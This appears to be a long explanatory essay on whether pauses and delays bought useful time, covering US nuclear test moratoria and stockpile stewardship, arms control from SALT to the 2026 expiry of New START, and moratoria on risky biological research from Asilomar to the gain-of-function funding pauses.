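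The results go into computer models, which scientists check against records of more than 1,000 past tests. Early models represented a weapon in one or two dimensions, but modelling a crack or uneven corrosion requires three. In 1996 the programme's first large computer passed a trillion calculations a second. Planners wanted 100 trillion within about a decade and reached that target in 2005. El Capitan, which Livermore brought into use in 2024, performs more than 1.7 million trillion calculations a second.

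Computers cannot supply missing measurements of matter as hot and dense as the inside of an exploding weapon, so Livermore built the National Ignition Facility, in which 192 laser beams compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. Construction began in 1997 and took 12 years instead of the expected six or so, and it cost about $3.5 billion instead of a little over $1 billion. The facility then missed its 2012 target for *ignition*, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver. It achieved ignition in December 2022, 30 years after the last US test, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

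To turn all this into a judgement about a weapon, the laboratories compare its *margin* $M$ with their *uncertainty* $U$. The margin is how far the expected performance exceeds the minimum needed, and they want

$$\frac{M}{U} > 1.$$

Suppose a primary must release 5 units of energy to ignite the secondary. If scientists expect it to release 7, give or take 1, the margin is 2 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is also 2. If ageing reduces the expected figure to 6.5 and a replacement part increases the uncertainty to 1.5, the ratio falls to 1, and they need to fix the weapon or learn more about it.

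In August 1995 Clinton also announced new safeguards to accompany a complete test ban. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* traces them to the safeguards of 1963. Every year the laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to test. If officials could no longer certify a type of weapon essential to deterrence, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test. The safeguards gave the moratorium a condition for ending it, which the 1958–1961 moratorium never had, and gave the laboratories an annual deadline.

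The programme started at around $4.5 billion a year. By 2016 Congress was providing $8.8 billion for all work on nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, though this includes repairing weapons and running factories as well as research. Some of the science would have happened anyway, because Livermore had been building ever larger fusion lasers since the 1970s and computers were improving fast. But the laboratories would have had much less reason to pay for expensive substitutes for testing while they could still test.

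### Does confidence in the weapons erode?

Ogle's colleagues thought they had learned from the first halt not to be overconfident. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told a congressional panel in 1985 that designers had trusted their theories and computer models too much and had approved some weapons without testing them, only some of which later worked. He also described a much more recent weapon that had already entered production when it failed badly in an additional test, which someone had insisted on and which covered conditions that the earlier tests had not.

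The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Clinton signed it at once, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Pierce Corden, a former US arms-control official, lists verification and doubts about maintaining weapons without tests among the main concerns. Critics argued that small changes would accumulate as engineers replaced worn parts, while the people who had learned their trade from real tests retired (someone who was 30 at the last American test is now 64).

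They had some evidence. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cites earlier findings that the laboratories were struggling to keep their best people, partly because industry offered attractive careers. In the 2000s, engineers refurbishing a submarine warhead found that nobody could still make Fogbank, one of its materials. Factories had kept poor records and most of the staff who knew the process had left, so rediscovering it took years.

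The laboratories reply that the stockpile of 1992 was much better tested than that of 1958, and that they can avoid the worst risks by staying close to designs that worked. They also say they understand the weapons better than they did when they could test them. Their research on plutonium, for example, suggested in 2006 that most types of pit would last about a century or longer. The National Research Council's committee agreed that the country could keep its weapons reliable without tests if it paid for the work and kept the necessary staff. The annual reviews have never led a president to order a test.

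I think the laboratories have the better case on old designs, since Thorn's examples mostly involved new weapons or untried conditions. Their case is weaker for warheads with many new parts. The designers of the 1950s were also confident until they tested, so Thorn's warning is still hard to answer fully.

### Since October 2025

In late October 2025 President Trump announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the order went to the Pentagon, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify whether the order meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

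In November President Vladimir Putin said that Russia did not plan to abandon its commitments but would respond if the United States or others tested. Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the comprehensive treaty in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries had ratified the treaty by September 2026, but it was still not in force because all 44 named countries, including the United States, must ratify it. That month Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova, 2026, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*).

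The United States would now need longer to resume testing than it did in 1961. Official plans from the 2010s allowed six to ten months for a simple explosion and two to three years for one with full instruments. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too, and would catch up in knowledge. China has carried out only about 45 tests, so it has far more to learn from new ones than the United States, which has carried out about 1,000 and has three decades of experience with stockpile stewardship.

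The visible American preparations so far include better ways of detecting other countries' tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment to help detect the kind of muffled, or decoupled, test that China is allegedly conducting in secret. In October 2026 the Trump administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Decoupling and site visits held up the Geneva talks more than 60 years ago. Scientists have since made a great deal of progress on detecting decoupled tests, but access to another country's sites still depends on its government's consent.

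## Arms control treaties from SALT to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear arsenals in November 1969, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The limits they agreed to in 1972 gave them five years to negotiate a more lasting agreement, but both spent much of that time adding warheads. In the 1990s, Americans and Russians worked together to take thousands of weapons out of service. The five-year extension of New START in 2021 led to three meetings but no new treaty.

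### Five years to negotiate a lasting treaty

On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines) at roughly 1,700 for the United States and 2,400 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted the lower number partly because they had more long-range bombers, which the freeze did not cover.

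The Interim Agreement was openly meant to buy time. According to the text reproduced by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear dangers, it would last five years unless the two sides replaced it sooner with "more complete measures". They also promised to keep negotiating.

The freeze may have prevented a good deal of building. During the talks, the Soviet Union went from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a short history of the agreement. The talks lasted two and a half years, so five more years at the same pace would have added another 1,000. But the Soviet Union was about to start putting better missiles into its existing silos and might have dug few new ones anyway.

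Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. American engineers had just learned to fit several on one missile. A *multiple-warhead missile*, often called a MIRV, has a small steerable stage that releases its warheads one by one towards different targets. The United States began deploying such missiles in 1970, when the Soviet Union had yet to test one. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* explains that negotiators did not restrict these missiles because of the American lead, and that this omission seriously undercut the value of the limits on launchers.

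In 1970 each government proposed a ban on multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), in a form the other was sure to reject. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal had no inspections and allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up.

The table gives rounded American estimates from the period for warheads on long-range missiles and bombers.

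| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 5,800 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 8,200 |
| 1977 | 8,500 | 4,000 | 12,500 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 | 15,200 |

The total number of warheads rose by about half during the five years of the Interim Agreement, without either side breaking it. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three, which added 1,100 warheads and no launchers. It also fitted 31 submarines with missiles that carried about ten warheads each. The Soviet Union tested its first multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975.

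These warheads made the problem worse in a way the totals don't show. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker can destroy at most 500 silos, even by firing all 1,000 missiles. With ten per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve, so both governments would have a much stronger reason to fire first in a crisis.

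The agreement didn't cause this build-up. American engineers had developed multiple warheads in the 1960s, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty largely removed that reason, but the deployments continued. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences a few years earlier.

Diplomats kept negotiating, as they had promised. The US Senate insisted that any future treaty set equal limits, and in November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on an outline that allowed each side 2,400 launchers and bombers, including 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. The United States was already planning about 1,290 of those missiles, so the limit would barely have constrained its plans. Disputes over cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber then took more than four years to settle. The two sides signed SALT II in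 June 1979, nearly two years after the Interim Agreement expired. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter asked the Senate to put off ratification. The Senate never voted on the treaty, though both sides largely kept to the limits until 1986.

### Arms control as a way to compete

Both sides made poor use of the time, judged by the purpose written into the Interim Agreement, but some American officials had another purpose. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer distinguished three aims governments have in arms talks: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers usually want more than one, and Maurer argued that the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the ABM Treaty.

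Maurer's work on declassified American records focuses mostly on the use of arms control to gain an advantage. Around 1970 the Soviet Union was building missiles faster than the United States, while Congress was reluctant to pay for new weapons during the Vietnam War. Pentagon officials thought that a limit on numbers would stop the Soviet Union where it was ahead and shift the competition to accuracy, multiple warheads and quieter submarines, where American engineers were stronger. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) recommended that present-day governments use the same approach to offset an enemy's strengths.

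The Pentagon's next move fits this account. Weeks after the signing, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that he could support the agreements only if Congress also funded a new missile submarine and a new bomber. He wanted to use the time the agreements bought to modernise the arsenal.

However, the American lead in multiple warheads lasted only about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads once engineers had mastered the technique, and by the late 1970s many American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. The Interim Agreement could therefore have given the United States an advantage for a few years at most. Maurer's records also show what Americans hoped to gain, but they don't establish that the agreement delivered it.

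### Inspectors and dismantlers

Results were very different after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, which Soviet leaders had refused to allow for 30 years, and each side stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

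The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in July 1991, after nine years of talks. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, under rules that undercounted bomber weapons. Five months later the Soviet Union broke up, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had more than 3,000 of the warheads between them, and many people feared that unpaid guards and scientists would sell weapons, material or skills.

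The US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had already persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the problem. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid for secure railway wagons and storage, cutting up submarines, blowing up silos, and civilian research jobs for weapons scientists. The programme started slowly because American officials had to reach agreements with each new government and buy American goods where they could. By 1996 the last warheads had left Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus for Russia. By 2013 the programme had counted about 7,600 long-range warheads taken out of service and had helped destroy more than 900 land-based missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines.

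Some of this would have happened without the programme. Soviet missiles were wearing out and Russia could not afford to replace them all. At one point Hans Kristensen, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), expected Russia to fall below 500 long-range missiles and bombers within five years, less than a third of what START allowed. A government that far under a limit is not cutting because of it. But a warhead can remain usable after its missile has worn out, and Ukraine might have kept its weapons longer without offers of money and security assurances. The programme probably contributed most by making the work faster and safer.

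The joint work on securing nuclear material also had to happen while Russia allowed it. In 2013 Russia let the main agreement behind the programme lapse, and at the end of 2014 it told American officials it would stop most of that work. If the United States had spent the 1990s studying the problem, it could not have made up the lost time later.

### Whether restraint or Gorbachev made the cuts possible

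Political change in Moscow probably mattered most, judging by the timing. Reagan proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1981. Soviet negotiators walked out two years later, when the United States began deploying its own missiles in Europe. The two sides reached no agreement until Gorbachev was willing to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and let inspectors in. SALT had been in place, formally or informally, since 1972 without producing a similar agreement.

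In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from bases abroad. Gorbachev replied with similar steps about a week later. Over the next few years, with no inspectors and hardly any negotiation, the two countries took thousands of weapons out of service that no treaty had ever limited.

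Still, the earlier talks produced agreements that remained useful. The two sides had already settled what counted as a launcher and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. For SALT, Soviet leaders had also set up a commission, known as the Big Five, to settle arguments between the army, the diplomats and the weapons industry. It later prepared Soviet positions for the INF and START talks. Without it, Gorbachev, who had only six years in power, might have needed longer to turn a decision into a treaty.

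Gorbachev gave arms control more credit than that. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament* quotes him calling the arms race both a result and a cause of the Cold War, and the decision to reduce arms "an important step on the road to ending confrontation". If he was right, the cuts of the late 1980s were both a result of better relations and a cause of them. But he was talking about reductions, and SALT reduced very little. He also had reason to present his own decisions as important.

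SALT probably made the later treaties quicker to write but did not cause them. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign the Interim Agreement in 1972 to wait for a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power 13 years later.

### The five-year extension of New START

START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took less than a year to negotiate, since the two sides could reuse much of the old text. Its main limits were 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). For the first time, inspectors could ask to count the warheads on a particular missile. Both countries met the limits by February 2018.

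As with the safeguards of 1963, supporters of New START had to promise spending on weapons to get the treaty through the Senate. The Obama administration planned to give the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories about $8.5 billion a year, and the figure is now about $20 billion.

President Obama called New START one step on a longer journey, but no further treaty followed. In 2013 President Vladimir Putin turned down talks on cutting deployed strategic warheads by another third. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into arms control talks, but China refused. That October, as New START neared expiry, Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year in return for a one-year extension. The two sides could not agree on how to verify the freeze.

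Presidents Biden and Putin extended New START for five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Biden administration officials said the extension would buy time and space for follow-on talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*. They hoped those talks would cover the short-range weapons and new types of long-range weapons that the treaty left out.

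In June 2021 the US and Russian presidents announced a dialogue to "lay the groundwork for future arms control" (White House, *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability*, 2021). Delegations met in July and again on 30 September, when they set up two working groups, one on the principles and aims of future arms control and the other on weapons and actions with strategic effects. Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, saw this as a step towards the first meaningful progress in nearly a decade. The third meeting, in January 2022, was mostly about Russia's demands over Ukraine and NATO.

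The United States broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* notes, however, that the State Department gave a more nuanced answer when asked whether it had suspended the talks. The two sides had met three times within six months, and New START still had four years to run.

Verification under the treaty then broke down. Both sides had halted inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022, when the United States gave notice that it wanted to resume them, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. The following January, the State Department said it could not certify Russia's compliance (Korda, 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*). Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its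 participation in the treaty, and in March a senior diplomat said Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*).

Russia also said it would keep to the numerical limits, and it seems to have done so. In January 2025 the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times during 2024, but had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above it. The extension therefore kept both arsenals roughly level for five years, but it did not produce a successor treaty.

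A treaty differs from the hospital wards in the ten-week example because one side can't build it alone. If two governments would work at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, their joint rate is about

$$r' = \min(r_1, r_2).$$

Arms control stalls when one side stops working on it, however hard the other tries. In 2023 the Biden administration offered talks without preconditions, but Russia refused to negotiate while the United States was arming Ukraine. By late 2025 Russia wanted to keep New START's limits, and the United States would not commit to doing so. The two countries made almost no progress together throughout this period, although the side holding it back had changed.

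Critics thought at the time that Biden had given away leverage. The Washington defence think tank CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* criticises the extension for being unconditional. Some experts had called for a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith over the weapons missing from the treaty. Russia's offer of October 2020 is some evidence that a close deadline worked. But a one-year extension would have expired on 5 February 2022, less than three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Unless the two sides had finished a much more ambitious treaty within that year, they would have had no agreed limits when the war began.

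### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Envoys in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, Trump rejected an extension and asked for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*).

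Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, defended the decision by noting that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. NIPP (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, quoted the argument with approval. The argument is fair about inspections and data but weaker about the number of warheads, since the State Department itself had found no large breach.

American officials want the next treaty to cover every type of Russian nuclear weapon and to deal with China's growing arsenal. Such a treaty would be better than New START if anyone could negotiate it. China says Russia and the United States must make deep cuts first, so an American government that insists on including China may wait a long time.

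In August, after six months without limits, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks would be long and meticulous and should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In October the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told RIA Novosti that US and Russian officials met only occasionally, on the margins of other events.

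Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi did not repeat the demand that America and Russia make cuts first, which may be a small opening. But the leaders announced no arms control negotiations and gave no dates, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the result "woefully insufficient". In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he proposed that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces to create better conditions for talks. Like the Interim Agreement, the freeze would be meant to gain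 time for negotiation.

The United States could quickly go from 1,550 deployed warheads to about 3,500 by returning stored warheads to its missiles, according to *Life after New START* (2026), an analysis on a website that tracks Russian forces. Balzer (2026) argued in late October, in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, that the administration would be right to start doing this. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has said that his country will keep to the old limits only as long as the United States does. Russia could add warheads too, so the restraint of the past 15 years could end much faster than the two sides could negotiate a replacement treaty.

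### Did arms control buy useful time?

In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the British-American strategist Colin Gray argued that countries arm because they are political rivals, so limiting their weapons does not remove the cause. He thought rivals who expect they may fight won't give up weapons they think they will need. They will sign only when relations have improved or when the limits take away little they want, and by then the treaty makes little difference. On this view, SALT could not have bought useful time, because neither side gave up anything it badly wanted.

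Much of the record fits Gray's argument. The 1974 limit on multiple-warhead missiles was slightly above American plans, deep cuts came only after Soviet policy had changed, and talks on a successor to New START collapsed as soon as relations broke down. A supporter of arms control, writing on Arms Control Wonk (2018), conceded that the more friction there is between major powers, the less use they see in it. But the same writer thought that keeping the chance of war low before a crisis begins was very useful, a benefit Gray's argument tends to leave out.

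Other parts of the record fit Gray's argument less well. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the 1972 agreements less than three weeks after the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Russia kept roughly to New START's limits during its worst period of relations with Washington in decades. Returning stored warheads to existing missiles costs far less than building new ones, which weakens the reply Gray might have made, that Russia could not afford to build more.

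People who think arms control bought time argue that limits and inspections gave each side a better idea of what the other was building, so planners had less reason to assume the worst. FAS's *The Aftermath* reports that both countries planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the New START limits. Supporters add that regular talks kept diplomats in contact, and that a less frightening West may have made it easier for a Soviet leader to take risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits treaties with allowing the enormous reductions since the Cold War. The two arsenals fell from more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 8,000 today, excluding retired ones, but relations improved at the same time, so the decline alone can't show how much the treaties contributed.

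We can test the two views against what each government planned to build before it began negotiating. In 1969 Nixon wanted missile defences at up to 12 sites. The ABM Treaty allowed two, later reduced to one, and the United States closed its only site in 1976. The treaty seems to have limited what the United States built, though the Senate had approved the first sites by a single vote and might have stopped the rest anyway. Soviet plans matter more for SALT, because the freeze delayed nothing if the Soviet Union was already about to stop building silos in 1972.

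Comparing weapons that a treaty limited with those it left alone also helps to show the treaty's effect. In the 1970s launcher numbers stayed fairly level while warheads multiplied, which suggests that the limits worked but shifted the competition to warheads. After 1991 short-range weapons fell steeply with no treaty, which suggests that politics alone was enough to bring cuts. For the period in between, Kremlin records from 1985 to 1987 could show whether the earlier restraint helped to make cuts possible. It did if Gorbachev's advisers cited their experience of SALT as a reason to trust the Americans, and it probably didn't if they talked only about the economy and the danger of war.

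The next few years may further test Gray's claim that limits mostly record what governments would do anyway. The claim will look stronger if relations stay bad and both countries remain near 1,550 deployed warheads with no agreement. If either moves quickly towards 3,500, New START was probably limiting deployments. For now the result is hard to interpret, because Russia says its restraint depends on American restraint, which is already an informal kind of arms control.

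## Pauses in risky biological research

Biologists can pause their own experiments, and a government can stop funding them, without waiting for a rival, whereas either government in a treaty can hold up the other. There have been four prominent pauses in biological research of this kind since 1974. Each time, the people who called the pause wanted to work out how the research could continue safely, or whether it should. Only those who called the first pause kept roughly to their schedule.

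All four cases involve the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | Main rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No fixed length, but a meeting due in early 1975 | 7 months | NIH guidelines, June 1976 |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | US funding rules, February 2013 |
| US funding, 2014 | No end date | 38 months | Review framework, December 2017 |
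| US funding, 2025 | At least until a policy due in 120 days | Probably still in force after 19 months | Ban and review system, July 2026 |

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA joined together from different organisms. By 1973 scientists could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The scientists mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried about what would happen if a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus escaped.

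In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that used DNA from animal viruses. They wanted this moratorium to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the bacteria spreading. They asked the US National Institutes of Health to appoint a committee to organise experiments on the risks and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting of scientists early the next year. As far as anyone knows, everybody observed the moratorium.

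About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in late February 1975, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists disagreed for most of the four days. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without replacing it. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that any guidelines would become law. Then the lawyers explained how much a laboratory might owe if its bacteria harmed someone, which seems to have made the scientists more willing to agree. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone approved it the next morning.

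The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead if researchers matched the precautions to the estimated risk. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended and took 16 months to turn this principle into detailed guidelines. In the meantime, scientists followed the Asilomar statement.

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary room where researchers followed good safety practices, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. They also graded the bacteria. A strain qualified as EK2, the middle grade, only if no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could partly trade one kind of containment for the other. Experiments with primate DNA, which was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people, required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or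 a P3 laboratory with safer EK3 bacteria. NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment altogether.

No EK2 strain of weakened E. coli existed when the Asilomar conference ended. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, led a team that spent more than a year breeding one, and NIH approved it in 1976. Many experiments could not start until the team had finished. The moratorium officially lasted seven months, but some of the riskier experiments were delayed about two years.

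Experiments to measure the risks took even longer. The NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested whether bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus could infect mice. They had to wait for a suitable high-security laboratory, and a local resident sued to stop them. They published their first results in 1979, almost five years after Berg called for such work in his letter. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself.

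This is a case of learning by exposure, because Berg's group had asked everyone to put off this kind of experiment. If the moratorium had continued until someone measured the risk, it might never have ended. NIH let research resume under strict rules, which allowed scientists to find out that the rules were stricter than necessary. The agency relaxed them in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments required little more than ordinary laboratory care.

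### Who set the agenda

Critics of Asilomar usually say that scientists set the agenda and made it too narrow. The organisers limited the discussion to the accidental escape of bacteria and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Hardly anyone at the meeting represented the public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained later that year that scientists were making public policy in private. Historians such as Susan Wright have since argued that the organisers protected their research from outside control by treating the problem as a technical one that containment could solve.

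The critics were right that weapons mattered. Around that time, the Soviet government was setting up a large secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, though scientists meeting in California could hardly have stopped it. The narrow agenda is probably a large part of why 140 people reached agreement in four days.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months, which became seven, while a board of residents from outside the field studied the question. The board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and the council made this law in February 1977. The residents came to much the same answer as the scientists, but they had considered the same narrow question.

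The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards. NIH (2026) also published a comparison of the two, which shows how much the original agenda still matters. The current guidelines apply to laboratories that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft would also apply to toxins and to natural germs that cause disease in people. Some dangerous natural germs already come under separate rules. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

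Some guidelines would probably have appeared without the moratorium. Scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked for them, and a British working party was studying the same risks. But the moratorium gave the people who wanted to do the experiments a strong reason to finish the rules, since that was how they would get back to work.

### The bird flu halt of 2012

In late 2011 it emerged that two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about half of those with confirmed infections have died. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the teams publish their results without the key details.

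On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They wanted to give governments and international organisations time to discuss how it should proceed.

The planned 60-day halt was nearly long enough to settle whether to publish the papers. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing them in full. On 30 March, ten days after the halt was due to end, the American board changed its position and supported publishing revised versions. The day before, the US government had issued a policy telling funding agencies to search their grants for *dual-use research of concern*, meaning work that someone could easily misuse to do serious harm. Both papers had been published by June.

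The researchers had meanwhile extended the halt because governments had not decided which experiments to fund or what safety conditions to require. They ended it in January 2013 but told colleagues in countries without rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American rules came a month later. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, would fund such a study only if it met several conditions, including that it addressed an important public health question and that no safer method would work.

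Nobody settled whether the experiments were worth the risk. Supporters thought the results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics thought one escape could kill more people than the research would save. Neither side had good estimates of the risks or benefits, and the flu researchers, unlike Berg's group, had not asked anyone to produce them.

It is also hard to credit the halt with the rules that did follow, because the dispute over the two papers had begun earlier and might well have pushed the US government to act anyway. The halt did keep the disputed work from expanding while officials decided what to do about it. The search policy of March 2012 remained official policy until 2026, but HHS replaced its H5N1 funding rules after less than five years.

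### The funding pause of 2014

The bird flu studies were *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Most such research is harmless. The dispute is about the small part that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous.

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. On 17 October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research likely to make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or harmful. It planned to use the pause to assess the research's risks and benefits and write a policy. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

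Critics say the pause missed other work. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, wrote that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH has maintained that this work did not meet its definition. Officials and their critics could not agree on what the pause covered, so it is difficult to know how much research it delayed.

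This time the government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to try to estimate the missing numbers in a risk–benefit study, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. The consultants could estimate how much worse an accident with an altered virus would be than one with a natural strain. They could say much less about how often accidents happen, because there was so little data on laboratory mistakes. Researchers could have collected such data during a long pause, since doing so required no gain-of-function research.

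The advisory board concluded in a May 2016 report that only a small subset of gain-of-function research, which it called *gain-of-function research of concern*, was risky enough to need extra oversight. It recommended reviewing such projects before funding them. The White House published similar guidance in January 2017. HHS adopted its own framework that December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

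The board's report came 19 months after the pause began, and the framework came 19 months after the report, so researchers spent half the pause waiting for officials to turn advice into rules. A change of president during that wait probably added to the delay. Klotz and Koblentz, two specialists in biological weapons policy, pointed out that the new rules came after six years of debate. They considered the principles reasonable but thought HHS could strengthen the review process.

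### Four reviews in seven years

Under the 2017 framework, an agency such as NIH had to notice that a proposal might create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and refer it to a panel of HHS officials. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that as of July 2025 the panel's website listed only four projects since 2018. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

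For comparison, NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the dual-use policies. Most were never candidates for the HHS panel, because working with a dangerous pathogen doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. Still, four is very few for a system that took more than three years to set up.

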